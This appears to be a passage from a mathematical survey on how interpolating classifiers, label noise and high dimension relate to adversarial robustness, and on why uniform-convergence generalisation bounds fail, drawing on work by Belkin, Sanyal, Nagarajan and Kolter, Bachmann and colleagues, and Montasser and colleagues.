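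The proof applies to any learner that fits the labels, however it works. If the learner is also consistent, and the two labels are nowhere equally likely, the probability of drawing an input where it disagrees with the Bayes classifier goes to zero. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) compares these inputs to the raisins in raisin bread, which are everywhere but take up almost no room. For any fixed attack size, the robust risk still goes to 100%.

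Learners that fit noisy labels exactly are the clearest case of average convergence without sup-norm convergence. A learner could have avoided the 100-interval classifier by choosing another function in its class, but every learner that interpolates noisy labels has this problem. With labels of $-1$ and $+1$, one wrong label in the sample is enough to make the largest difference from the Bayes classifier 2, and more data adds more wrong labels. In regression, the learner's error at a training example equals the noise there. If the noise is normal, the largest error is typically at least 3.4 standard deviations with 1,000 examples and 5 with a million, so the sup-norm error grows while the average error shrinks.

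Convergence can fail even at a single fixed input. Belkin and colleagues cite an older interpolating scheme by Devroye and colleagues, which averages over all the examples instead of the nearest $k$. It is consistent, but with noisy labels it almost surely doesn't converge at any given input, even if the target is constant. Belkin and colleagues expect their own schemes to behave similarly. So Barati and colleagues' description of neural networks as converging pointwise but not uniformly overstates how well these learners converge.

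Uniform convergence over a class fails here too, because with 5% label noise the training error is zero and the risk is at least 5%, however large the sample.

### The distance to the nearest wrong label

The theorem describes the limit of infinite data, and how much data it takes to approach that limit depends heavily on the dimension. If a million samples are spread evenly over the unit cube in $d$ dimensions and 5% of them, or 50,000, have wrong labels, then a smaller cube that contains one mislabeled sample on average has sides of length $50{,}000^{-1/d}$.

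| Dimension | Side of a cube with one wrong label on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 |
| 2 | 0.0045 |
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.90 |

In one dimension, almost every input is very close to a mislabelled sample, but in a hundred dimensions, the nearest mislabelled sample differs from a typical input by more than half the full range in at least one coordinate. It would take $10^{100}$ wrong labels to expect one within a cube of side 0.1 around the input.

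The region mislabelled because of each wrong label can also shrink as the dimension grows. Belkin and colleagues analyse a second scheme, which divides the space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional counterparts, with training examples at the corners, and interpolates linearly inside each one. If one corner has a wrong label and the others are correct, the scheme mislabels $1/2^d$ of the shape, where $d$ is the dimension. This fraction is a quarter in two dimensions and about 0.1% in ten.

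The measurements by Yang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is far from the regime the theorem describes. With a handful of images removed, the smallest distance between differently labelled test and training images was about seven times the usual attack size. A mislabelled training image within reach of an attack on a correctly labelled test image would have made that distance much smaller. So attacks on CIFAR-10 can't work by moving a test image onto a mislabelled training image. If wrong labels contribute to adversarial examples there, the network must be extending those labels well beyond the mislabelled images.

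### A bound for finite samples

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, turned the density argument into a bound with explicit sample sizes. Let $\eta$ be the noise rate, $\rho$ the attack size and $N$ the number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ needed to cover the region where the data lie. If the number of samples $m$ satisfies

$$m \geq \frac{8N}{\eta}\log\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

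then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that interpolates them has a robust risk of at least one quarter.

Some balls may contain so little probability that no sample lands in them, so the proof discards any ball with probability below $1/(2N)$. There are at most $N$ of these, so the remaining balls hold at least half of the probability. Each remaining ball almost certainly receives a wrong label, which puts every input in that ball at risk. The other factor of one half in the bound arises because the proof considers only the more common of the two true classes.

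For inputs between 0 and 1, with $\rho = 0.01$ and 5% noise, $N$ is 100 and the formula requires about 133,000 samples for 95% confidence. Evenly spread inputs need far fewer, since about 290 samples would put a quarter of them within 0.01 of a wrong label on average. The formula's number is larger because it has to hold for every distribution, however uneven.

In high dimension, the required sample is too large to collect. Paleka and Sanyal roughly estimate its size at $10^{784}$ for MNIST with $\rho = 0.2$. Counting cubes with sides of 0.2 gives a covering number nearer $10^{548}$, which is still far too large.

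A better proof couldn't remove this problem for interpolating classifiers in general, because in high dimension a learner can fit noise exactly and remain robust at any realistic sample size. Paleka and Sanyal consider inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions and a classifier that is correct everywhere except exactly at the mislabelled samples. Random points on the sphere are nearly always far apart, so even with $1.01^d$ samples, the robust risk against attacks shorter than a quarter of the radius goes to zero as $d$ grows. At the dimension of CIFAR-10 images, $d = 3{,}072$, $1.01^d$ is about 19 trillion.

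### Networks trained on noisy labels

Label noise harms real networks at sample sizes far below these. Sanyal and colleagues first tested this on a toy problem with 4,000 training images. They made each one by adding random noise to one of two MNIST digits, a 0 and a 1, and then flipped some of the labels. They attacked the trained networks with a 400-step search that could change each pixel by up to 64/255.

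The 2021 conference version by Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues reports results for three levels of pixel noise. At a variance of 0.1, the images of each digit were so alike that the network couldn't memorise the wrong labels, and both its test error and its error under attack stayed low. At 0.5, the network memorised all the wrong labels and both errors rose, the error under attack more steeply. At 0.3, the case closest to benign overfitting, test error remained very low once the network began to memorise wrong labels, but error under attack rose rapidly.

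With early stopping at 20 iterations, the network had far fewer adversarial examples than after 160. At 20 iterations it classified the correctly labelled training images well but had not yet fitted the wrong labels, whereas by 160 it had fitted every label. In the network's last hidden layer, most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images, as the theory predicts. Belkin notes that practitioners rarely train networks to exact interpolation, so the theorem's main assumption often holds only approximately.

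Sanyal and colleagues found a similar pattern on the full MNIST set and, in the conference version, for three networks on CIFAR-10, where they gave random labels to a varying share of the training images. Error under attack rose sharply with the noise rate, while ordinary test error rose much more slowly. Paleka and Sanyal read off the curves for one of the CIFAR-10 networks that its error under attack was about 80% both at a noise rate of 70% with an attack of 0.001 per pixel and at a noise rate of 10% with an attack of 0.004.

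These two points are hard to reconcile with the covering bound. If the data vary along $k$ dimensions, an attack a quarter of the size should need about $4^k$ times as much noise to do the same damage. The actual ratio was 7, which gives a $k$ of about 1.4. Salvatore and colleagues estimated 10 to 20 dimensions for a single class of these images, and even 10 dimensions would predict a ratio of about a million.

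Adversarial training makes a network less likely to fit wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. An ordinary network fitted all the labels, whereas an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 training examples, 994 of which had random labels. These figures seem to support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that robust training ignores label noise. If the experiment used all 60,000 training images, about 8,100 labels would have been wrong, and the robust network would still have fitted about 7,000 of them.

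Avoiding memorisation also has a drawback, because correctly labelled but unusual images are hard to distinguish from mislabelled ones. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks failed on atypical training images and on the test images that resembled them. They think this partly explains why robust training lowers ordinary accuracy.

### Why networks spread the damage

Paleka and Sanyal attribute the gap between the bound and the experiments to inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some of the functions that fit its data over others. They illustrate this with data on a horizontal line in the plane. One learner fits each wrong label by changing its output at that single point. The other must use a T-shaped region, whose narrow stem touches the line at the mislabelled point and whose wide head lies just above the line. Both are accurate on the data, but an attacker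 can make the second learner err by pushing any input under the head of a T upwards. About $1/\eta$ samples (20 at 5% noise) are enough to make a substantial share of the inputs vulnerable.

They give some evidence that networks behave like the second learner, which fits the earlier point that most directions of attack lead away from natural images. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that for networks with one hidden layer, a number of samples polynomial in the width and the dimension is enough to guarantee a substantial robust risk.

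A simple example from Sanyal and colleagues shows that the choice of hypothesis class can prevent the damage. The inputs lie in short intervals around whole numbers, and the correct label depends only on the parity of certain binary digits of the whole number. A parity rule must give each interval a single label, so it can't fit a stray wrong label, and the parity rule with the lowest training error is correct and robust. A union of intervals can isolate each wrongly labeled point and reach zero training error and zero test error against the correct labels, but every union of intervals that fits the noisy data has a robust risk of at least 10%.

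### Random mistakes and human mistakes

These experiments and theorems concern random label errors, which are close to the worst kind. Paleka and Sanyal showed that random errors do at least half as much damage as errors placed by an adversary, if the attack size doubles and the training set grows by a logarithmic factor.

Human labeling mistakes seem to harm robustness much less than random label noise. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit every label exactly on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which each label was the majority vote of three human annotators. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. On both datasets, these networks were more robust than networks trained with the same amount of random label noise. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human mistakes was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

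They attribute this to people mostly mislabelling unusual images, which have few others near them. A wrong label in a sparse region endangers few inputs, but random noise also puts wrong labels in crowded regions, where they endanger more. They found that the images people mislabelled were indeed less typical, measured by how much worse a network does on an image when that image is left out of its training data.

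A 9% rate of human labeling error added little to the vulnerability that the CIFAR-10 network already had, so the few mistakes in the original labels are unlikely to account for much of it. This weakens the case that label noise explains adversarial examples in practice.

### Recent results on the cost of interpolation

Hardly any of these results rule out an interpolating learner that is both accurate and robust at moderate sample sizes. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, do so for regression, where the learner estimates a smooth function from values with normal noise. They define adversarial risk as the average, over inputs, of the largest squared error that an attacker can cause by moving the input up to a distance $r$. For functions of bounded slope, the best estimators achieve an adversarial risk of the order of $r^2 + n^{-2/(2+d)}$.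 An estimator that fits every training value to within $\delta$ must pay an additional cost of the order of

$$\int \mathbb{E}\max_{i\,:\,\|X_i - x\| \leq r} \big(|\xi_i| - \delta\big)_+^2\, dx,$$

where $\xi_i$ is the noise in the $i$th training value and the subscript $+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The attacker moves the input to the noisiest training point within reach, where the estimator has reproduced the noise.

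Suppose the inputs fill a unit square evenly, the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.01, and the fit is exact. With 10,000 samples, the attacker can reach about four of them from a typical input, and the integral is about 2.3 times the noise variance. With a million samples, those figures rise to about 400 samples and 10 times the variance. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". For an estimator that doesn't interpolate, both terms of the best rate stay the same or shrink as the number of samples grows.

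They also construct interpolating estimators that attain the bound up to a constant factor, so the bound overstates the penalty for fitting noise by at most that factor. The penalty disappears if there is no noise, or if $\delta$ is large enough that the estimator need not follow the noise. The second case agrees with what Sanyal and colleagues saw with early stopping.

Results in high dimension are more favourable to interpolation. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2023 theorem by Chen and colleagues that adversarially trained linear classifiers can have near-optimal ordinary and robust risk when perturbations are moderate. The theorem is compatible with Peng and Yang's bound, which assumes that the dimension stays fixed as the sample grows. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all work on benign overfitting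 in neural networks requires the dimension to be much larger than the number of data points. Whether interpolation must harm robustness therefore depends on how densely the samples fill the space, which for images depends on the dimension assigned to them.

### Adversarial examples with clean labels

The theorem of Belkin and colleagues doesn't apply when every training label agrees with the Bayes classifier, because step 2 of its proof requires wrong labels. In that case, interpolation doesn't prevent sup-norm convergence, but it doesn't guarantee it either. In the one-dimensional example from Narang and colleagues, all the labels are correct and the learner fits them exactly, yet its robust risk goes to 1.

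Sanyal and colleagues state that removing wrong labels is not enough to make networks robust, and that networks are much more vulnerable than they would be from memorised noise alone. They suspect that poor internal representations are another cause. To test this, they trained one network on the 100 fine classes of CIFAR-100 and merged its outputs into the dataset's coarse classes, and trained another directly on the coarse classes. The network trained on fine classes had a lower error under attack at every attack size tested. Both networks saw the same images, and the coarse labels follow from the fine ones, so a difference in label noise can't easily explain the result.

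## Two concentric spheres and the failure of generalisation bounds

Uniform convergence over a class fails for learners that fit noisy labels exactly. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, showed that it can also fail when every label is correct and the classifier is right on nearly all new inputs. One of their classifiers is a neural network that mislabels a slightly shifted copy of every training input, much as a network with adversarial examples would. But their result concerns ordinary risk, and working out what it implies about small perturbations takes some care.

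### Bounds that grow with the training set

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on risk, calculated from the training error and a measure of the complexity of the hypothesis class. For large networks, bounds that count the weights usually exceed 1, so they guarantee nothing. Researchers therefore tried bounds based on the size of the learned weights, or on how far training moved them. They hoped that gradient descent selects hypotheses from a much smaller class than the full network can represent.

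Nagarajan and Kolter found that bounds of this kind can get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, one image at a time, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. With $m$ training images, the test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.43}$, but two published bounds grew roughly as $m^{0.68}$. At those rates, sixteen times as much data divides the test error by 3.3 and multiplies the bounds by 6.6. When each training step used 32 images, the bounds fell as $m^{-0.23}$, more slowly than the test error, which fell as $m^{-0.44}$.

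To find out whether any measure of complexity could avoid this problem, Nagarajan and Kolter considered the smallest class that a valid bound can use.

### Only the functions that training outputs

Choose a collection $\mathcal{T}$ of training sets that contains a random training set with probability at least $1-\delta$. Let $\mathcal{H}_{\mathcal{T}}$ contain the learner's output on each of these training sets and nothing else. The tightest possible bound is the smallest value that

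$$\sup_{S \in \mathcal{T}}\ \sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}_{\mathcal{T}}} |R(h) - R_S(h)|$$

can take over all choices of $\mathcal{T}$. Removing more functions from the class would leave out some that the learner outputs on these training sets, so the bound would no longer cover them.

The weak point is that $h$ and $S$ vary separately. The bound must cover the error of a hypothesis on its own training set, but also its error on every other training set in $\mathcal{T}$. Suppose that for each training set $S$ we can construct a "bad" set $S'$ on which the learner's output $h_S$ is always wrong. Suppose also that $S'$ is just as typical as $S$, meaning that if $S$ is a random training set, $S'$ has the same distribution. Take $\delta = 0.05$. Then:

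- $S$ lies outside $\mathcal{T}$ with probability at most 5%.
- $S'$ lies outside $\mathcal{T}$ with probability at most 5%, because it has the same distribution.
- $h_S$ has a risk above some small $\varepsilon$ with probability at most 5%.
- $h_S$ gets some of $S'$ right with probability at most 3.3%, in the linear example below.

These add up to less than 19%, so some training set avoids all four. The hypothesis $h_S$ learned from that set is in the class and has a risk of at most $\varepsilon$, but it misclassifies every point in $S'$, which is in $\mathcal{T}$. The bound is therefore at least $1 - \varepsilon$. Leaving the bad sets out of $\mathcal{T}$ doesn't help, because each hypothesis has a different bad set and $\mathcal{T}$ can omit only 5% of training sets in total.

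### A linear classifier that memorises noise

In the linear example, each input has a few signal coordinates and $D$ noise coordinates. The signal is $2y\,u$, where $y$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt{m}$. The noise coordinates are independent and normal with variance $32/D$, so the noise vector has a squared length of about 32. The learner starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step per example. Its signal weights are then $2m\,u$, and its noise weights are the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

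With $m = 1{,}000$ and $D = 1{,}000{,}000$, the margins come out as follows, each with a random spread of about 1:

| Input | Signal part | Noise part | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New input | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

A training example's own noise vector is part of the weights, so it adds its squared length to the margin. The noise in a new input is nearly perpendicular to the weights and adds almost nothing. The classifier therefore gets only about 0.004% of new inputs wrong. But if we reverse the noise in every training example and keep the signal and the label, the classifier gets every reversed example wrong. Since normal noise is symmetric, the reversed set has the same distribution as an ordinary training set, so it is a bad set of the required kind.

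Nagarajan and Kolter proved that for any $\varepsilon$ and any $\delta$ below a quarter, the tightest two-sided bound is at least $1-\varepsilon$ once $D$ exceeds $m$ by a logarithmic factor and a constant. A standard bound for linear classifiers does badly here for a related reason. It is proportional to the length of the weight vector divided by the margin and by $\sqrt{m}$. The weight vector has length $6\sqrt{m}$, so the $\sqrt{m}$ cancels and more data never improves the bound.

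### The sphere experiment

To see whether this happens in a network with ordinary training, Nagarajan and Kolter adapted a dataset from *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018). The inputs lie on two spheres centred on the origin, and each input is labelled by its sphere. The original radii were 1 and 1.3, according to *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019), but Nagarajan and Kolter used 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. A classifier that checks whether an input is more than 1.05 from the origin makes no mistakes.

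The experiment used a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. The training set size $m$ ranged from 4,096 to 65,536, and training stopped when 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.5}$, so it dropped by a factor of about four over this range.

They then moved every training point straight outwards or inwards to the other sphere and gave it the correct label for that sphere. The network's accuracy on these shifted points was 0%, even with about 60,000 of them. If the two classes are equally common, the shifted set has the same distribution as a training set, because the points are evenly distributed over each sphere. The bad-set argument therefore applies again, although here it rests on a measurement of the trained network rather than a proof.

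In two-dimensional slices through the input space, the decision boundary near a training point bulges away from that point and past the other sphere, so the network wrongly gives the point and its shifted copy the same label. Near new inputs, the boundary mostly runs between the spheres, where it should be. Nagarajan and Kolter conjectured that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny fluctuations whose positions depend on the training set.

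### Bad sets and small perturbations

The shifted points resemble adversarial examples. Each one is 0.1 away from an input of length 1 or 1.1, a change of about 0.003 per coordinate. The network classifies the original correctly but misclassifies the shifted copy, and random test inputs almost never reveal such errors.

These adversarial examples differ from the usual kind because the shift changes the correct label. The network still predicts the original label at the shifted point, which is a mistake under the "exact-in-the-ball" definition of robust risk but not under the usual one. The network responds too little to a change in length near its training points, whereas an ordinary adversarial example exploits a network that responds too much to a change that shouldn't matter.

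The bulges are also far from nearly all new inputs. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes that in high dimension, two random points on a sphere of radius $r$ are about $r\sqrt{2}$ apart. Even with 65,536 training directions, the closest one to a new input on the unit sphere is typically about 1.3 away, so an attacker who can move the input by 0.1 can't get close to a shifted training point.

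The failure of a bound doesn't prove that new inputs are vulnerable. Nagarajan and Kolter describe an artificial learner whose inputs have a normal distribution centred on zero. It labels everything correctly except the exact negatives $-x$ of its training inputs $x$. The risk is zero, but the negatives form a bad set, so the tightest two-sided bound is 1. In 1,000 dimensions, with 60,000 examples and unit variance in each coordinate, new inputs are about 45 away from a typical misclassified point, and practically none lies within 30 of any such point. In one dimension, with as many examples, most inputs lie within 0.0001 of a misclassified point. The bound fails equally badly in both cases, but the learner has adversarial examples near typical inputs only in one dimension.

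The linear classifier is vulnerable to small changes in new inputs, but not because of the bad set. Reversing the noise moves an input by about 11, twice its length, whereas a much smaller change is enough to fool the classifier because a linear score changes fastest along its weight vector. With $m = 1{,}000$, the weight vector has length 190, so a change of length 0.04 in the worst direction lowers the margin by 7.6 and fools the classifier on nearly every new input. No change shorter than 0.063 would fool a classifier with only the signal weights. The memorised noise therefore harms robustness here, but showing this requires calculating distances to the boundary, which the failed bound doesn't provide.

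A successful bound would not have ruled out adversarial examples either, as the 100-interval classifier showed. On the spheres, even a small nonzero risk means that errors are close to inputs on average. Gilmer and colleagues proved an upper limit on the average distance from an input on the inner sphere to the nearest error on that sphere. The limit depends only on the error rate and the dimension, so it applies to any model. The average distance is greatest when all the errors form a single cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. In 1,000 dimensions, it is then about 0.074 for an error rate of 1%, 0.098 for 0.1% and 0.15 for one in a million. These errors are on the same sphere as the original input, so the correct label doesn't change.

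A bound that guaranteed an error rate of 0.1% would therefore be compatible with an average distance to the nearest error of less than 0.1, and the distance would be smaller still if the errors lay in scattered pockets. Three networks in *Adversarial Spheres* followed a similar relationship between error rate and distance, although one had 29 million parameters and another was a simple quadratic model. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that the networks' boundaries were well behaved given their error rates. On these data, adversarial examples don't require an unusually complicated boundary and can occur simply because the dimension is high and the error rate is not zero.

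### Infinitely wide networks

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, proved that the same failure occurs in infinitely wide networks and traced it to one parameter. With suitable scaling and a squared loss, training such a network to completion gives the same function as regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel $K$. If $X$ contains the training inputs and $\mathbf{y}$ their labels, the trained score is

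$$f(x) = K(x, X)\,K(X, X)^{-1}\,\mathbf{y},$$

which equals the correct label at every training input.

The explanation depends on how ReLU networks respond to the length of an input. Without biases (the constants added in each layer), doubling the input doubles the score, so the network assigns a single label to each whole ray from the origin. It can't separate an inner point from the outer point directly beyond it. Bachmann and colleagues allowed a bias in the output layer only. Their formula then implies that the score is a straight line along every ray, and that all these lines start from the same value $c$ at the origin:

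$$f(\alpha x) = c + \alpha\,\big(f(x) - c\big), \qquad \alpha \geq 0.$$

The inner sphere has radius 1 and label $+1$, and the outer sphere has radius 1.11 and label $-1$, as in the paper's experiments. On the ray through an inner training point, the score is $c$ at the origin and 1 at radius 1, so for $c$ above 1 it reaches zero at radius $c/(c-1)$. This zero lies inside the outer sphere only if $c$ is more than about 10.1. On the ray through an outer training point, the score reaches zero at radius $1.11c/(c+1)$, which is outside the inner sphere only if $c$ is more than about 9.1.

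Accuracy on the shifted points can therefore take only three values. It is 0% when $c$ is below 9.1 and 100% when $c$ is above 10.1. In between, the network correctly classifies only the shifted points that came from the outer sphere. All points in a class switch together because the conditions don't depend on the direction of the ray. In experiments with spheres in 100 dimensions, Bachmann and colleagues saw these jumps at the sample sizes they had predicted.

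The formula also explains how the network can still be accurate on new inputs. Suppose $c = 5$. On rays through inner training points, the score reaches zero at radius 1.25, outside the outer sphere. On rays through outer training points, it reaches zero at 0.925, inside the inner sphere. These crossings are the bulges. If the slope on a new ray is the average of the slopes on those two kinds of ray, the score crosses zero at about 1.06, between the spheres.

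### What a larger output bias changes

The constant $c$ depends on $\beta$, the standard deviation of the output bias before training. Kernel regression picks the function with the smallest penalty among those that fit the data, and $c$ adds $c^2/\beta^2$ to that penalty. When $\beta$ is small, a large constant adds a large penalty, so the learner fits the labels by adjusting the slope separately near each training direction.

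More data raises $c$. Using an averaged version of the kernel matrix, Bachmann and colleagues found that $c$ approaches

$$\frac{r_1 + r_2}{r_2 - r_1},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two radii. For 1 and 1.11 this is about 19.2, well above both thresholds, and the boundary then lies exactly halfway between the spheres. So in this model the bad set disappears once the sample is large enough.

Their remedy is to increase $\beta$, which raises $c$ without more data. In their experiments, this raised accuracy on the shifted points from 0% to 100% and also improved test accuracy. A finite network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units showed the same jumps when they trained it by gradient descent with the squared loss. But for any given sample, $c$ levels off as $\beta$ grows, so the remedy may not be enough if the sample is too small.

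The remedy removes only this particular bad set. Once the network classifies the shifted points correctly, the proof that the bound must fail no longer applies, but that doesn't provide a bound that works. It doesn't establish robustness either, because Bachmann and colleagues tested only shifts along the ray. When $c$ is just above 10.1, the boundary on an inner training ray lies just short of the outer sphere, so the network barely classifies the shifted point correctly.

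They also tested whether one could split the network into a clean part, suitable for uniform convergence, and a noisy part responsible for the errors. They broke the kernel's prediction into its natural components, called eigenfunctions, and kept the one that contributed most. This component alone reached perfect training and test accuracy, but with small samples it still failed on the shifted points. None of the other combinations they tried did better than random guessing on those points. This rules out the most natural way of splitting the network, but not every way.

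Bachmann and colleagues concluded that the failure comes from data in which only the length of an input matters, rather than from a deeper problem with networks. This is convincing for the spheres. Nagarajan and Kolter had found that their network made no errors on the shifted points when the outer radius was 2, which fits the formula, in which the thresholds for $c$ drop from about 10 to 1 and 2. But the explanation doesn't cover the linear example, where length plays no special role. In that example, adding a constant to every score would raise the margins of one class and lower those of the other, so it couldn't correct a reversed set with margins of about $-28$ in both classes.

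### One-sided bounds

A guarantee for new data needs only one direction of uniform convergence, that risk is not much higher than training error. The bad sets show a gap in the other direction, with 100% error on the sample and risk close to zero. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledged that their result doesn't apply to one-sided bounds, but argued that existing techniques bound both directions.

PAC-Bayes bounds are the hardest case for that argument, because researchers usually state them in one-sided form. They bound the average error of a network with randomly perturbed weights, and a further step converts this into a guarantee for a single network. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that two standard versions of this step lead back to two-sided convergence. For one of them, the bound in the linear example is at least about 0.22, however small the true risk. That is far too large to explain an error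 rate near zero, though it is below the value near 1 for the other bounds.

*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) accepts that existing proofs bound both directions, but points out that one-sided uniform convergence always follows from consistency. In the linear example, every classifier in the reduced class has a risk of at most $\varepsilon$, so its risk can't exceed its training error by more than $\varepsilon$. This one-sided bound is less helpful than it sounds, because it relies on our having already shown that the risk is small. The 2020 paper treats this as largely a question of viewpoint, since one can prove uniform convergence first or derive it afterwards.

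The same paper suggests considering only predictors that have zero error on the sample at hand. For these, one-sided and two-sided convergence are the same. The bad-set argument no longer works, because $h_S$ is wrong on $S'$ and is therefore excluded when the sample is $S'$.

But this restriction isn't enough by itself. If we reverse the signal weights in the linear example and keep the noise weights, the weight vector keeps the same length. The margin on training examples is about $-4 + 32 = 28$, so the classifier still fits all of them, but on new inputs it is about $-4$, so the classifier gets nearly all of them wrong. A useful bound on classifiers that fit the sample must therefore exclude this one, which a limit on the length of the weights can't do.

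Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, proposed applying uniform convergence to a substitute for the learned classifier. The substitute may fit the training data less well, but it belongs to a class with a small uniform bound. In the linear example, the substitute could be the learned classifier with its noise weights set to zero. It makes no errors and disagrees with the original on about 0.004% of new inputs, so the original's risk is at most about that. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this substitute and objected that a bound for it doesn't fully explain the original's success. The objection is fair, because the low rate of disagreement needs its own proof. That proof relies on new noise being independent of the memorised noise, which uniform convergence doesn't use.

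Two papers from 2026 leave the dispute largely unchanged. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* describes Nagarajan and Kolter's result as fundamentally about cases where training loss exceeds true loss, and notes that no such result is possible for one-sided bounds. It also cites work on high-dimensional regression in which even one-sided uniform convergence fails although learning succeeds. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* still describes bounds based on uniform convergence as loose in the settings relevant to deep learning, and sometimes at odds with how error changes as the amount of data grows.

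Nagarajan and Kolter had suggested algorithmic stability as an alternative, which measures how much the learner's output changes when one training example changes. But the 2026 paper on stability finds that standard stability bounds can also be uninformative for large networks that fit all their data, and argues that no single classical mechanism is likely to explain every case. In the linear example, the learner is stable on average but not at every input. Removing one training example changes the score at a typical new input by about 0.03, but at the removed example itself by about 32.

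## Generalisation bounds for the robust loss

Since a bound on ordinary risk doesn't show where the errors are, a more direct approach is to apply the same theory to a loss that counts adversarial examples. If $U(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations of $x$, the robust loss of a hypothesis $h$ on an example $(x,y)$ is

$$\ell_U(h;(x,y)) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h(z) \neq y \text{ for some } z \in U(x),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

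The average of the robust loss over the data distribution is the robust risk, and its average over the training sample is the robust training error. If the robust loss converges uniformly over the class, then with enough data the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every hypothesis at once. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, for example, a learner that reaches a robust training error of 1% has a robust risk of at most 3%.

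The 100-interval classifier usually has zero ordinary training error on a sample of moderate size. But if an attacker may move the input by 0.005, its robust loss is 1 at every training example, so a learner that minimises robust training error rejects it after one example. If the attacker may move the input by only 0.001, the robust risk is about 20%, and the chance that 50 examples all have a robust loss of 0 is still only about 1 in 70,000.

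The guarantee is still an average over inputs. A robust risk of 0.1% allows adversarial examples near one fresh input in a thousand, and it doesn't limit errors that an attacker can't reach from typical inputs. So uniform convergence of the robust loss, together with a low robust training error, would make adversarial examples rare but wouldn't rule them out, and it wouldn't imply sup-norm convergence.

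### The VC dimension under attack

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, worked out when this kind of uniform convergence holds. They define the adversarial VC dimension as the largest number of labelled examples on which the class can produce every possible pattern of robust losses. If this number is $d$, then a sample of the order of

$$\frac{d\log(d/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

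is enough for a learner that minimises robust training error to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best robust risk in the class.

For linear classifiers on $n$ input coordinates, the ordinary VC dimension is $n+1$, and Cullina and colleagues proved that the adversarial VC dimension is also $n+1$ for all the usual ways of measuring a perturbation's size. We can rescale the weights so that a perturbation of size 1 can change the score by at most 1. An attacker limited to perturbations of size up to $r$ then succeeds exactly when the margin is at most $r$. The attack only raises the threshold from 0 to $r$ for every example, which doesn't let the class produce all patterns on a larger set.

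This doesn't make linear classifiers robust. The linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on 3s and 7s misclassified 99% of the images under attack. The theorem implies only that, with enough data, the classifier's robust training error would have been close to 99% too, so its designers could have found the problem using only the training images.

For other classes the two dimensions can be very different. In one example from Cullina and colleagues, the inputs are points with whole-number coordinates, and each hypothesis outputs $+1$ at a single point and $-1$ everywhere else. The VC dimension is 1, because no hypothesis outputs $+1$ at two points. Now suppose an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 1, and the examples are $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, both labelled $-1$. The attacker can reach $(0,0)$ from both examples, $(0,1)$ only from the first, $(1,0)$ only from the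 second and $(1,1)$ from neither. The four hypotheses that output $+1$ at these points therefore produce all four patterns of robust loss on these examples. The same construction with $n$ coordinates gives an adversarial VC dimension of at least $n$.

### A class that defeats every proper learner

In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) built a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, however many examples it is given.

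They start with $m$ inputs whose perturbation balls don't overlap, all with the true label $+1$. For each subset $B$ of these inputs, the class has a hypothesis $h_B$ that outputs $-1$ at one point in the ball around each input in $B$, and $+1$ everywhere else. None of these error points is one of the original inputs, and no two hypotheses share an error point.

The class has VC dimension at most 1 because no pair of points can take all four labellings. Two error points of the same hypothesis always receive equal labels, and two error points of different hypotheses never both receive $-1$. But $h_B$ has robust loss 1 on exactly the inputs in $B$, and $B$ can be any subset, so the class produces all $2^m$ patterns of robust loss.

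To make proper learners fail, Montasser and colleagues use $3m$ inputs and keep only the hypotheses for which $B$ has exactly $m$ members. The data distribution is uniform over $2m$ of these inputs. One hypothesis in the class is perfectly robust for this distribution because its errors all lie near the other $m$ inputs.

Suppose that $m = 1{,}000$ and that the learner sees 1,000 examples. Every label is $+1$, and every hypothesis in the class has zero ordinary risk, so the examples show only which inputs occurred. The learner must output a hypothesis that errs near 1,000 of the 3,000 inputs. It can choose one that errs only near unseen inputs, which makes its robust training error zero. But at least half of the unseen inputs belong to the distribution, and the examples don't show which. If the distribution's 2,000 inputs are chosen at random, then on average at least 500 of the hypothesis's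 1,000 errors lie near inputs in the distribution, so the expected robust risk is at least 25%.

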